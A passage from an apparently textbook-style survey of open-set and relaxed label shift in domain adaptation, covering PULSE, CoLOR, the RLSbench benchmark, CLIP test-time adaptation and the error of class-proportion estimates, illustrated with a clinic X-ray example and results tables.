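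In 2022, Garg and colleagues tested PULSE on photographs, newsgroup posts, measurements of mouse cells (Tabula Muris), and images of breast tumours (BreakHis) and skin diseases (DermNet). They chose some classes at random, merged them into one new class that appeared only in the target, and divided each remaining class at random between source and target. They then removed the target labels. The new class made up 22% to 64% of the target, depending on the dataset.

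They compared PULSE with an unadapted classifier, with solving separate PU problems, and with earlier methods for open set domain adaptation, in which a new class appears and the known classes may change in unspecified ways. These methods usually try to align source and target features, as domain-adversarial training does, and classify uncertain examples as new. The table gives target accuracy (%), and its last two columns give the error in the estimated share of the new class, in percentage points. The column for earlier methods shows the most accurate one in the main results for each dataset.

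| Data | Source only | Earlier methods | Separate PU | PULSE | Share error, separate PU | Share error, PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.1 | 70.4 | 83.6 | 86.1 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.6 | 47.3 | 36.3 | 63.4 | 29.8 | 7.8 |
| Entity30 | 32.0 | 42.2 | 50.7 | 58.0 | 39.4 | 5.4 |
| Newsgroups | 39.3 | 43.4 | 52.1 | 62.2 | 37.3 | 6.1 |
| Tabula Muris | 33.8 | 76.5 | 85.9 | 87.8 | 30.7 | 5.8 |
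| BreakHis | 70.0 | 71.5 | 75.6 | 79.1 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| DermNet | 41.4 | 43.8 | 46.0 | 48.9 | 31.3 | 4.3 |

PULSE was the most accurate method on every dataset. Solving separate PU problems worked well on CIFAR-10 but did worse than no adaptation on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. There, this approach classified almost everything as new, so it recognised 99.1% of the new images but only 22.6% of the known ones. PULSE recognised 63.5% of the new images, so separate problems would still suit a clinic that only wanted to miss as few new cases as possible. PULSE also usually gave the best estimate of the new share, but on CIFAR-100 a plain discriminator between source and target did better, with an error of 4.6 points.

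The comparison with the earlier methods is less conclusive than it looks in the table. The simulated shifts satisfy the main OSLS assumption exactly, whereas the earlier methods address a broader problem. They also used default settings, including a fixed uncertainty threshold for rejecting examples, which may not suit datasets with different shares of new examples. Garg and colleagues report that changing this threshold and removing the alignment terms improved the earlier methods, so part of PULSE's lead probably comes from tuning. PULSE's advantage over solving separate PU problems is better evidence, because both approaches used BBE and CVIR on the same data.

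### The error bound and its limits

Garg and colleagues also bound the error of the BBE estimates for the known classes, before PULSE divides them by their sum. For each known class j, let aⱼ be the share of its members whose score for that class is above the best threshold, and let bⱼ be the corresponding share of all other target examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, and if both samples are large enough, the total error over the k known classes is at most

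Σ (1 − q(j)) bⱼ/aⱼ + O(√(k³ log(4k/δ)/n) + √(k² log(4k/δ)/m))

where n and m are the numbers of source and target examples and the sum runs over the known classes.

The sum disappears if only patients in a class receive the top scores for that class, and the estimates then converge to the true shares. Otherwise it remains however much data the clinic collects. If half of the pneumonia patients and 2% of everyone else receive the top scores for pneumonia, the estimate is too high by 0.82 × 0.02/0.5, or about 3 percentage points. With ten times as many classes, the bound requires about a thousand times as many source examples, though this may be pessimistic. The bound extends to the share of the new class only if the estimated proportions of the known classes are nearly right.

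On CIFAR-10, the examples with the highest scores for each class did mostly belong to that class, and the proportion that did fell as the range of scores widened. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that PULSE may fail on data where no such range exists, and that dividing the shares by their sum is a heuristic. Their theory for CVIR does not cover networks with more parameters than training examples. A gap also remains between their necessary and sufficient conditions, and they had not tested the case where the features of the known classes change.

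### A model that allows the classes to overlap

Strong positivity and separability both require inputs that the new class never produces. Normal distributions do not satisfy either condition, since each of them gives some probability to every possible value. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, replace these conditions with an assumption about how the classes differ. If f₀ is the distribution of features in one known class, every other class, including the new one, must satisfy

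f(x) = f₀(x) exp(a + b·φ(x))

where φ(x) is a list of features that the clinic chooses, and the numbers a and b differ from class to class. The distribution f₀ can have any shape. If φ is the density of the lungs on an X-ray, each additional unit of density must multiply the odds of the new disease against health by the same factor. Normal distributions with different means and the same variance fit this model.

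Liu and colleagues prove that the model determines all the proportions if the classes have different values of b, the new class is present in the target, and no feature is redundant. The features must also take enough different values. With a single yes-or-no feature, such as the classifier's flag, the model can represent almost any new class, so many different proportions fit the data.

They fit the model with an EM procedure like the one for MLLS, but each round must also update the description of the new class by fitting a logistic regression to the labelled and unlabelled data together. The likelihood can have several local maxima, so they recommend starting from several points. They also compute confidence intervals, which include all the proportions whose likelihood is below the maximum by no more than chance would explain. To their knowledge, these are the first valid confidence intervals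 for OSLS.

The simulated data came from four normal distributions, three for known classes and one for a new class, with 1,200 source and 1,200 target examples. The new class made up 40% of the target. The new method's estimate of that share was typically off by 4 percentage points, compared with 10 for PULSE, and its 95% intervals contained the true shares in 93% to 95% of runs. This test favours the new method because the data satisfy its model exactly and violate PULSE's assumptions.

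A more realistic test used 2,000 mobile phones, each described by 20 features such as weight and memory. The phones fell into four price ranges, and the most expensive range was the new class.

| Price range | True share | New method | 95% interval | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 20.7% | 18.5–23.0% | 11.2% |
| Second | 20% | 18.8% | 16.6–21.0% | 13.3% |
| Third | 20% | 19.1% | 17.0–21.4% | 36.8% |
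| Highest (new) | 40% | 41.4% | 38.7–44.2% | 38.8% |

PULSE's estimate for the new class was slightly closer to the truth, but its estimates for the known classes were badly wrong. It greatly overestimated the share of the third price range, which is next to the new one and presumably resembles it most. The new method classified 94.5% of phones correctly, compared with 78.9% for PULSE.

One small table of phone specifications is weak evidence, and phones in ordered price ranges may suit a model in which each feature changes the odds steadily. Liu and colleagues suggest using a trained network's features as φ for images, but their experiments did not include images. They leave cases where the model is wrong or has very many features to future work. A clinic again cannot use source data to test the assumption about the new disease, because none of the patients in that data have it.

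### When the known classes change as well

PULSE and the density model both assume label shift among the known classes. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) drops this assumption. When a new class appears, the distribution of the known classes, which the paper calls the background, may also change. For example, one subtype of pneumonia could become much more common than another.

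They prove that strong positivity is then no longer enough. For any algorithm, there is a problem that satisfies strong positivity and has a perfect classifier, but on which the algorithm's expected error is at least 50%. Suppose, for example, that pneumonia is the only known class, and half of its source X-rays are hazy and half dense. In the target, half of all X-rays are again hazy and half dense. Perhaps all the pneumonia patients now have hazy X-rays and a new disease produces the dense ones, or the other way round. Strong positivity holds in both cases, since the new disease never produces one of the two kinds. The clinic's data are the same in both cases, and any classifier's error rates in the two add up to 1, so its error is at least 50% in one of them.

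Chaudhari and colleagues assume instead that some classifier separates the new class perfectly from the known ones, and that any target input from a known class could also have come from that class in the source. Such inputs may become more or less common, but a target input that could not have occurred in the source must belong to the new class.

CoLOR (Constrained Learning for Open-set Recognition) trains a classifier to assign as many target examples as possible to the new class while assigning almost no source examples to it. Because the size of the new class is unknown, CoLOR trains one network with several outputs, each for a different possible size. Among the outputs that assign less than 1% of held-out source examples to the new class, it keeps the one that assigns the largest share of held-out target examples to it. The network also learns to classify the known classes from the same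 features.

If one subtype of pneumonia becomes more common, an ordinary discriminator between source and target can identify target patients by recognising that subtype and miss a rare new disease. Chaudhari and colleagues prove this for normally distributed data and linear models with more parameters than examples. They measure AUROC, the probability that a random example from the new class gets a higher novelty score than a random example from a known class, so guessing gives 0.5. When the new class is small and the background shift has a suitable size, the discriminator's AUROC is below 0.5 and that of a simplified CoLOR is above 0.9.

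Their experiments changed the mix of subtypes within known classes in two image collections, SUN397 (scenes) and CIFAR-100, and the mix of positive and negative opinions in Amazon product reviews. The new classes made up roughly 7% to 16% of the target on average, a much smaller share than in the tests of PULSE. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Method | SUN397, no background shift | SUN397, shifted | CIFAR-100, shifted | Amazon, shifted |
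|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| PULSE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| CoLOR | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

CoLOR's advantage is clear on SUN397, where it had the best AUROC in 14 of 15 trials. On the other two datasets, results varied so much between trials that the averages are less informative. CoLOR had the best AUROC in 10 of 25 trials on CIFAR-100 and 16 of 30 on the reviews. On a measure that combines recognising new examples with classifying known ones, PULSE scored slightly higher than CoLOR on CIFAR-100 (0.62 against 0.59).

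PULSE was already far behind CoLOR and the discriminator on SUN397 without background shift, so these results do not show that background shift is the main reason for its poor performance. The small size of the new class may be partly responsible, since Chaudhari and colleagues found that existing methods became much worse at detecting new classes as those classes became rarer.

CoLOR's assumption also excludes cases that PULSE can handle. In the table of five X-ray types, every type occurs in at least 10% of source patients. CoLOR could not label any of them new without exceeding its 1% limit, so it would miss the new disease completely, while PULSE would estimate its share correctly. If the clinic replaced its X-ray machine and the images looked unlike anything in the source, CoLOR could classify every patient as having a new disease.

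Ren, Guo and Yan (2026), in *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift*, object that members of one known class can differ more from each other than a new class differs from some other known class. A single cut-off for how unusual an example looks will then cause mistakes. They assume only that, near each known class, its own members are closer to it than examples of the new class are. This allows some changes in appearance that CoLOR's assumption rules out. But a new disease that looks just like pneumonia on an X-ray would violate this assumption too, and the clinic would need another kind of test to find it.

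## The RLSbench test of adaptation methods under combined shifts

*RLSbench*, a benchmark that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Amazon published in 2023, tests how adaptation methods perform when class proportions and class features change together. For example, a clinic may face a higher disease rate and start using a new X-ray machine in the same winter. The paper cites the COVID-19 epidemic as a real case, in which the share of positive tests rose and fell while treatment protocols, the ages of infected people and the virus itself were also changing.

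Earlier benchmarks could not show how badly methods handle this combination. Collections such as Office-Home, DomainNet and WILDS contain the same classes in several versions, for example photographs and drawings of the same objects, or tissue images from different hospitals. Researchers train on one version and test on another. But according to the project page for *RLSbench*, the class proportions in most of these benchmarks hardly differ between versions. Relying on equal proportions therefore does not hurt a method's results there, and researchers could spend years improving methods that fail as soon as the proportions change.

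Researchers already knew that DANN and CDANN, which match source and target features, have this weakness. Several groups had proposed fixes, but they simulated the shifts in different ways, so their results were hard to compare. Some had also tuned their methods on labelled target data, which a real clinic would not have.

### Relaxed label shift

*RLSbench* calls its setting relaxed label shift. The class proportions may change arbitrarily, while the features of each class may change only to a limited degree:

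max D(p(x|y), q(x|y)) ≤ ε, where the maximum runs over all classes y

Here D is a measure of distance between distributions, and ε is a small number. Setting ε to zero gives ordinary label shift. Because of the maximum, the limit applies to every class, so a large change in the appearance of one rare disease breaks the assumption even if every other class is unchanged.

The definition does not specify which distance to use, and the choice matters. One option is the Wasserstein-infinity distance, which is the furthest that any image has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a new machine makes every X-ray very slightly brighter, this distance is small. Another option is total variation, which measures how little the two distributions overlap. It could be large for the same machine because almost no image is exactly the same as before. If instead the machine ruins one X-ray in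 a hundred and leaves the rest alone, total variation is at most 1% but the Wasserstein-infinity distance is large. A third option is to measure the distance between a network's features, to ignore changes that don't matter for the diagnosis.

A clinic can't check whether ε is small. It would need to know which target patients are diseased, and even then a limited sample of images couldn't establish that two distributions are very close. Nor has anyone worked out in what sense the shifts in the standard datasets are small. RLSbench therefore proves no guarantee for relaxed label shift. In practice, the term refers to the changes in appearance in the chosen datasets, combined with changes in class proportions that the researchers introduced.

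### How the benchmark creates its shifts

*RLSbench* uses 14 datasets. Eleven contain images, including photographs of everyday objects, satellite photographs and images of tumour tissue. One contains online comments to classify as toxic or not, and two contain tables, from which the classifier predicts people's incomes or whether patients will return to hospital. The datasets provide 56 pairs of source and target. In some pairs the target is a held-out part of the source, so changing the class proportions produces ordinary label shift.

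For each pair, the researchers drew new target proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution centred on the original ones, then resampled the target to match. They set α to 10, 3, 1 and 0.5, with smaller values again giving larger shifts. If half the patients in the original target have the disease, the new disease rate typically differs from 50% by about 15 percentage points at α = 10 and about 41 points at α = 0.5. At α = 0.5, one of the two groups makes up less than 5% of patients in roughly half the draws. This α is divided among the classes, so with ten equally common classes a value of 1 here corresponds to 0.1 in the earlier experiments. The four severities and the original proportions, with two random draws each, turn the 56 pairs into 560.

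The researchers trained more than 30,000 models and estimate that the full benchmark takes about 70,000 hours on a single graphics processor. For each dataset, they chose the learning rate and regularisation that worked best for a source-only classifier on held-out source data, then used them for every adaptation method. They followed the original papers for method-specific settings. They also used held-out source data to decide when to stop training, so no target labels influenced these choices.

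### Self-training and test-time adaptation

Besides alignment methods such as DANN, CDANN and their importance-weighted versions, the benchmark covers two other families. One is self-training, in which the classifier labels the target data and then trains on these pseudo-labels as if they were correct. The simplest version, PseudoLabel, uses only predictions above a confidence threshold, set here at 90%.

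FixMatch takes the pseudo-label from a lightly altered copy of an image, such as a mirror image, and trains the network to predict that label for a heavily distorted copy. Noisy Student works in rounds. The first network learns from the source data and labels the target data. A new network then learns from both sets, starting from scratch and with some of its units switched off at random, and produces the labels for the next round.

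SENTRY is the only one of these methods designed for changing class proportions. It makes three heavily distorted copies of each target image. If the network's predictions for most of the copies match its prediction for the original, SENTRY trains the network to be more confident in its prediction for the original, and otherwise to be less confident. It also balances the classes during training, using pseudo-labels for the target images.

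Test-time adaptation methods adjust only a small part of a trained source classifier. Batch normalisation layers subtract an average from each internal signal and divide by a standard deviation. BN-adapt replaces the source averages and standard deviations in these layers with those from the target. TENT does the same, then adjusts a few of the layers' parameters to make the predictions more confident by lowering their entropy.

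### How changed proportions mislead these methods

*RLSbench* explains only in general terms that these methods suffer because they train on source and target data with different class proportions. The running example shows how this difference can harm self-training. In the target, a third of the flagged patients are healthy, compared with 11% in the source, so a third of the "disease" pseudo-labels are wrong, and a network that trains on them learns to repeat the mistakes. If only 2% of patients were diseased, 98 of every 114 flagged patients would be healthy.

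A confidence threshold does not necessarily help. A 90% threshold would keep only the dense X-rays, because the classifier's confidence is 97% on those and only 82% on clear ones. The network would then train on 152 patients per thousand, all pseudo-labelled as diseased, even though four fifths of the target population is healthy.

BN-adapt fails in a different way. Suppose one signal inside the network measures lung density. It averages 0 in healthy patients and 1 in diseased ones, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in both groups, and the network flags anyone above the overall average. If the source has equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients, that average is 0.5, and the network classifies about 89% of patients correctly. If a new machine adds 0.5 to every measurement, the unadapted network flags half of the healthy patients. BN-adapt computes the new average of 1.0, subtracts it,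 and restores accuracy to about 89%.

But if the machine stays the same and the disease rate falls to 20%, the average falls to 0.2. BN-adapt treats this like a change in the machine and flags everyone above 0.2, including 31% of healthy patients. Accuracy drops to 75%, whereas the network would have been right about 89% of patients without adaptation. BN-adapt matches the overall averages of the two populations when it should match the averages within each group. DANN makes the same mistake with whole distributions.

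TENT starts from this misadjusted network, which in the example now flags 44% of patients when 20% are diseased. Making the network's predictions more confident tends to entrench the false alarms. Minimising entropy also risks pushing the network to put every patient in the same class, since it can do so with perfect confidence.

### Results by severity and type of data

With the original proportions or a mild shift, adaptation often improved on the source-only classifier. Most of the image methods got clearly worse once α reached 1, and under the most severe shifts they often did worse than the source-only classifier. Noisy Student was the exception, but its gains were small to begin with. Its average accuracy was within 3 percentage points of the source-only classifier's on all eleven image datasets. On one of them, VisDA, where the source images are synthetic and the target images are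 real, FixMatch gained almost 19 points over the source-only classifier and Noisy Student gained 0.1.

The tabular methods followed the same pattern as the image methods. On the online comments, DANN and its weighted version deteriorated, while CDANN and PseudoLabel were less sensitive. The comments are the benchmark's only text dataset, so these results are weak evidence about text in general.

Methods designed for changing class proportions did no better. Under severe shifts, SENTRY and the weighted versions of DANN and CDANN also often fell below the source-only classifier. An additional experiment on Office-Home measured SENTRY's accuracy by shift severity. The table shows target accuracy (%) after training on product photographs. "Balanced FixMatch" also balances the classes during training.

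| Target and method | Original mix | α = 10 | α = 3 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photos, FixMatch | 71.4 | 71.5 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 75.5 |
| Real photos, balanced FixMatch | 74.7 | 74.0 | 72.1 | 73.1 | 70.4 |
| Real photos, SENTRY | 78.1 | 78.0 | 75.1 | 71.7 | 65.3 |
| Clip art, FixMatch | 41.5 | 44.0 | 44.2 | 48.4 | 39.4 |
| Clip art, balanced FixMatch | 45.5 | 44.8 | 43.6 | 50.0 | 37.4 |
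| Clip art, SENTRY | 45.8 | 46.5 | 41.4 | 40.3 | 27.3 |

Only comparisons within a column are fair, because a different class mix can make the target easier or harder. On real photographs, SENTRY's lead of 6.7 points over FixMatch becomes a deficit of 10.2. Balancing helps FixMatch when the class proportions are unaltered and hurts it under the most severe shift, the opposite of the benchmark's general finding. But the last two columns may rest on few images. When the target was a held-out set of product photographs, SENTRY scored 83.3% and 87.5% in these columns, which looks like five out of six images classified correctly and seven out of eight.

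The researchers ran this experiment because they had at first used batches of 96 images, while SENTRY's inventors had used 16. Smaller batches brought SENTRY's results into line with the published ones and improved FixMatch significantly. A clinic without target labels could not know which batch size to choose.

### Resampling and reweighting

The researchers combined two existing corrections into a procedure that works with almost any adaptation method:

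1. Resample the labelled source data so that every class is equally common.
2. Before each pass through the data, label the target with the current classifier and resample it so that every predicted class is equally common.
3. Train for one pass with the chosen adaptation method on the two balanced sets, then return to step 2 until training ends.
4. Estimate the target's class proportions from the finished classifier, by default with RLLS, using held-out source data and unlabelled target data.
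5. Multiply each predicted probability by the estimated proportion of its class and rescale.

Step 5 is the usual Bayes correction. It doesn't need to divide by the source proportions because step 1 made them equal. For test-time methods, the source-only classifier supplies the labels for resampling before adaptation.

In the lung-density example, the original network's predictions are good enough for step 2 to work. Resampling until half the patients are flagged raises the average density from 0.2 to about 0.44, close to the source's 0.5. BN-adapt then reaches about 88% accuracy instead of 75%. Reweighting with the true disease rate of 20% raises accuracy to about 92%, but it lowers the share of diseased patients the network recognises from 92% to 80%. A clinic that worries most about missed cases might therefore prefer to leave out the reweighting.

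The procedure is meant to separate the two problems. If resampling completely removed the difference in proportions, the adaptation method would only have to handle the change in features, and reweighting would then restore the correct proportions. With unlimited data, the weighted versions of DANN and CDANN make the same correction. The researchers suggest that these versions do worse in practice because, as Byrd and Lipton found, weights have little effect on large networks after long training. They think resampling may still work.

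The procedure often improved accuracy by 2 to 10 points under large shifts, and changed it by less than 0.5 points when there was no shift. The table gives average accuracy (%) over all the image datasets and severities.

| Method | No correction | Reweighting | Resampling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 68.9 | 69.0 | – | – |
| BN-adapt | 69.7 | 70.5 | 70.8 | 70.9 |
| TENT | 69.7 | 70.4 | 70.8 | 71.1 |
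| DANN | 70.9 | 71.7 | 71.6 | 71.8 |
| CDANN | 71.4 | 72.0 | 72.1 | 72.3 |
| FixMatch | 73.4 | 74.1 | 73.7 | 74.1 |
| Noisy Student | 69.7 | 69.6 | 69.5 | 69.6 |

These gains are much smaller than 2 to 10 points because two of the five severities involve little or no shift. Heavily distorting the training images, which involves no adaptation, also raised the source-only classifier's average accuracy from 66.0% to 68.9%, a larger gain than BN-adapt or TENT produced with both corrections. The researchers note that their source-only results are better than earlier published ones, so some of the gains that earlier papers credited to adaptation may have come from comparison with a weak baseline.

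Reweighting can hurt when the proportions have not changed much. In such cases, it slightly lowered the accuracy of BN-adapt, TENT and Noisy Student. On DomainNet, it lowered the source-only classifier's average accuracy from 50.5% to 48.2%. This is probably because a change in class features distorts the estimate in step 4. If half the clinic's patients are still diseased but a new machine raises the false-alarm rate to 17%, a confusion-matrix method infers a disease rate of 55%, and reweighting then makes the classifier even more likely to diagnose disease. Where the features had changed less, as with a repeat collection of CIFAR-10 images, reweighting did not hurt BN-adapt, TENT or Noisy Student, even without a shift in proportions.

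Adaptation and estimation can also improve each other. On images and tables, adapted classifiers generally estimated the class proportions better than source-only ones, though on tables only under severe shifts. On the online comments, the source-only classifier's estimates were slightly better.

### No method is best everywhere

With both corrections, FixMatch was the best method overall on images and CDANN on tabular data. On the online comments, the reweighted source-only classifier did best. The table shows average accuracy (%) on five of the image datasets before and after both corrections.

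| Data | Source only, uncorrected | BN-adapt | CDANN | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted or re-collected | 89.1 | 89.2 → 92.9 | 90.0 → 92.5 | 91.9 → 94.1 |
| Tumour tissue from other hospitals | 77.0 | 85.7 → 89.3 | 85.5 → 88.5 | 86.3 → 86.8 |
| Later satellite images | 69.0 | 65.5 → 65.6 | 60.8 → 55.2 | 68.4 → 66.7 |
| DomainNet, photos to art | 50.5 | 50.7 → 49.8 | 54.4 → 54.3 | 58.0 → 57.8 |
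| VisDA, synthetic to real | 53.4 | 60.0 → 58.8 | 72.6 → 75.3 | 72.0 → 73.8 |

BN-adapt was the best of the three on tumour tissue, perhaps because the hospitals' images differ mainly in colour and contrast, which a new average and standard deviation can largely remove. The same adjustment did little for DomainNet, where a photograph and a sketch of a dog differ in much more than brightness. On the satellite images, all three methods were worse than no adaptation, and the correction made CDANN another 5.6 points worse. As the impossibility theorems would suggest, a clinic can't tell from unlabelled X-rays which row of the table its situation resembles.

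For the text and tabular data, most of the benefit came from reweighting alone. It raised the source-only classifier from 86.8% to 89.1% on the comments and from 77.4% to 80.0% on the income data. The best adapted results were 89.3% and 80.8%. A clinic that works with patient records instead of images might reasonably try the estimate and the Bayes correction first and skip the adaptation.

### When to stop training

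A clinic also has to decide when to stop training, and it has labels only from the source. When RLSbench instead stopped training at the point with the best target accuracy, accuracy was about 2 points higher on images and about 8 points higher on tables. The gain on images grew with the severity of the shift. On the online comments, the gain was about 2 points without the corrections and negligible with them.

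These differences are as large as many improvements that papers report for new methods. Results are hardly comparable if one paper reports the best target accuracy reached during training, as the original IW-DANN paper did, and another doesn't.

Even with both corrections, performance fell short of what full information about the target would allow. RLSbench calls for better estimators to close this gap and for a mathematical account of how existing ones behave when class features change.

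### Limits of the design

RLSbench sets the class proportions at random, without regard to the change in features. In an epidemic the two are connected. For example, a new variant may raise the disease rate because it infects younger people, whose X-rays look different. The most severe settings also have extreme class proportions. If over 95% of patients are healthy, a classifier that calls everyone healthy is over 95% accurate, so part of the accuracy gain from reweighting comes from predicting common classes more often.

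RLSbench alters only the target proportions, and most of its source datasets have balanced classes. It argues that a developer can often choose the training data but has little control over where people use the classifier. That is sensible, but it leaves out cases like the clinic that trained on a year with 0.1% pneumonia and has few examples of the disease to learn from.

The networks are small and old by current standards. They include ResNets with 18 or 50 layers and the language model DistilBERT, and the researchers trained some of them from scratch. The results therefore show how adaptation methods of that period behaved, but they don't establish how a model with much broader training would behave.

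### Tests since 2025

In *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested estimates of class proportions under a mild version of relaxed label shift. Their method, VRLS, adds a penalty for overconfident predictions to the training loss and then estimates the proportions by maximum likelihood. To change the features, they blurred the test images slightly and altered their brightness by up to 10%, with a probability of 30%. A harsher version used a probability of 50%, stronger blur and brightness changes of up to 20%. Over 100 trials per setting, VRLS had a lower average error than ordinary MLLS across a range of shifts and sample sizes.

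The penalty lowers a network's confidence whether or not it is justified. At the strength Wu and colleagues used, a network trained on unlimited data would output about 71% when the correct probability of disease is 90%. The method can therefore help only where ordinary training causes more overconfidence than the penalty causes underconfidence.

Wu and colleagues considered using a re-collected version of CIFAR-10 as a natural test, but its images looked so different from the originals that they doubted ε was small. They acknowledge that relaxed label shift still lacks robust validation in practice. Their main experiments, on learning spread over up to 200 computers, assume ordinary label shift, so the reported gains of up to 20 points in accuracy are not evidence about the relaxed version.

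More recent work on adaptation often starts from CLIP, a model trained on a broad range of image-text pairs. CLIP can classify an image without labelled examples by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 ways of adapting CLIP to unlabelled test images. As in *RLSbench*, the best method depended on the shift. The table gives average accuracy (%), with the best result in each column in bold.

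| Method | New versions of ImageNet | Specialised datasets | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no adaptation | 57.2 | 63.8 | 25.5 |
| TPS, adjusts class descriptions | **63.0** | 65.2 | 27.4 |
| OnZeta, estimates the class mix | 59.9 | **69.4** | 29.4 |
| DeYO, adjusts normalisation layers | 57.9 | 64.3 | **35.0** |

Huang and colleagues then reordered the test images so that images of the same class tended to arrive together. Most methods stayed close to unadapted CLIP and became worse as the clustering increased. They didn't collapse the way older classifiers often do in such streams, and Huang and colleagues think CLIP's general knowledge of the classes keeps it stable. StatA and MOON, two methods designed for such streams, classify a whole batch together and take its class mix into account, and both benefited more as the clustering increased. When each class arrived separately,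 StatA reached 53.5% and MOON 71.0%.

So broad pretraining seems to make the failures less severe, but most methods still gain nothing from a class mix they could have used. The test also differs from the clinic's problem because reordering changes the mix within each batch but not the overall proportions. This is more like a disease that comes in waves than one that has become permanently rarer.

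CLIP can still collapse for other reasons. One method, TPT, adjusts the text prompt for each image and then resets it. When Huang and colleagues removed the resets in a separate experiment, accuracy fell below 10% within 2,000 images and ended at about 3%. *CLIPTTA* (Lafon, Vargas Hakim and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that minimising entropy can make models like CLIP drift towards wrong pseudo-labels and collapse onto a few classes. Its proposed loss, which is closer to the one used in CLIP's original training, consistently did better than entropy-based losses across 75 datasets. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found entropy the most reliable of the training signals they compared. The two findings may be compatible, since frequent resets prevent early mistakes from accumulating.

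*Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (Han, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies label shift estimation directly to CLIP. CLIP's training data have no fixed classes, so the source proportions are unknown, and Han and colleagues assume that all classes were equally common. They estimate the target proportions with a version of the EM procedure behind MLLS that relies more on the data as more images arrive. Average accuracy over 13 datasets rose from 66.0% to 67.3% with a larger version of CLIP and from 55.6% to 58.2% with a smaller one. The largest gain was on satellite images, where the smaller version improved from 31.6% to 40.3%.

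These gains are weak evidence about label shift, because Han and colleagues used standard test sets without skewing the class proportions. Their last step also divides the predicted probabilities by the estimated proportions, whereas the Bayes correction multiplies by them. Division makes sense if CLIP predicts some classes too often and the estimated proportions reflect this bias. Under a real change in proportions, it would move predictions in the wrong direction. For a hazy X-ray in the running example, dividing gives a disease probability of 0.86 instead of the correct 0.27.

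## How wrong the estimates become when class features change, and which weaker assumptions help

BBSE relies on the classifier flagging the same fraction of each class as before. A new X-ray machine, a new variant of the disease or a different mix of ages can change those fractions. The resulting error in the estimate doesn't shrink as the clinic sees more patients.

### The error of the confusion-matrix estimate

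Let A be the table of rates p(ŷ|y) in the source, with one column for each true class, and let B be the same table for the target, q(ŷ|y). If q holds the true target proportions, the clinic observes the prediction rates Bq, and BBSE multiplies them by A⁻¹. The error is therefore

estimate − q = A⁻¹Bq − q = A⁻¹(B − A)q

This is the inverse of the source table, times the change in the table, times the true proportions. Call the share of diseased patients that the classifier flags the detection rate. With two classes and a true disease rate r, the error in the estimated disease rate is

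[r × change in detection rate + (1 − r) × change in false-alarm rate] / (source detection rate − source false-alarm rate)

In the running example, the denominator is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. The table shows results for a true disease rate of 20% and an unlimited sample. The last column is the accuracy the clinic would calculate from its estimate if it assumed label shift.

| Change in the target | Flag rate | Estimated disease rate | True accuracy | Calculated accuracy |
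|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 20% | 88% | 88% |
| Detection falls to 60% | 20% | 14% | 84% | 89% |
| False alarms rise to 15% | 28% | 26% | 84% | 87% |
| Both | 24% | 20% | 80% | 88% |

In the last row, the two errors cancel, so the estimate is right by luck, but the classifier makes two thirds more mistakes than the clinic thinks.

A weak classifier magnifies these errors as it magnifies sampling noise. For the 60/40 classifier, the denominator is only 0.20, so the same 5-point rise in false alarms would raise the estimate from 20% to 40%. False alarms also matter more when the disease is rare. At a true rate of 1%, the same rise brings the original classifier's estimate to about 8%, whereas a fall in detection to 60% lowers the estimate by only 0.3 points.

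The formula bounds the error under relaxed label shift. If the feature distribution of each class changes by at most ε in total variation, the flag rate within each class also changes by at most ε, and the error in the estimate is at most ε/0.70. With ε = 0.05, the estimate could be off by up to about 7 percentage points. The clinic would have to know ε to use this bound.

### Two explanations for the same X-rays

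The clinic can't tell from the flags which case it is in. A flag rate of 24% fits a disease rate of 20% with detection at 80%, since 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.24. It also fits a disease rate of 28% with detection at 60%, since 0.28 × 0.60 + 0.72 × 0.10 = 0.24. If the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, any disease rate from about 16% to 100% can produce the same flag rate at some detection rate.

Looking at the X-rays themselves might not help. The table gives both explanations for the target counts in the running example, with diseased patients before the slash and healthy patients after it.

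| X-ray | Target, unlabelled | 20% diseased, features unchanged | 28% diseased, features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 760 | 40 / 720 | 112 / 648 |
| Hazy | 88 | 24 / 64 | 30 / 58 |
| Dense | 152 | 136 / 16 | 138 / 14 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 / 800 | 280 / 720 |

BBSE and MLLS both give 20% whichever explanation is true, and comparing the reweighted source X-rays with the target reveals no mismatch. After the Bayes correction, the clinic flags only dense X-rays, so it misses 64 of 200 diseased patients under the first explanation and 142 of 280 under the second.

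A clinic that can put bounds on its current detection and false alarm rates can at least calculate a range for the disease rate. If it is confident that the detection rate is between 60% and 90% and the false alarm rate is between 5% and 15%, a flag rate of 24% implies a disease rate between 12% and 35%, not counting sampling error.

### What the robustness theorems guarantee

Ideally, small violations of label shift would cause only small errors. *Label Shift Quantification with Robustness Guarantees via Distribution Feature Matching* (Dussap, Blanchard and Chérief-Abdellatif, 2023) studies a target in which most patients satisfy label shift but a share λ₀ come from some other distribution, for example because knee X-rays were misfiled. Its framework includes BBSE and kernel mean matching. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) describes the 2023 paper's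 estimator as robust to only a specific type of contamination, and proves a bound for maximum likelihood that depends on λ₀ but not on what the contaminating X-rays look like.

The type of contamination does affect the actual error. The table shows the estimated disease rate in the running example when contaminating X-rays make up 5% of an unlimited target sample and 20% of the other patients are diseased.

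| Contaminating X-rays | BBSE | MLLS |
|---|---|---|
| All clear | 18.3% | 18.7% |
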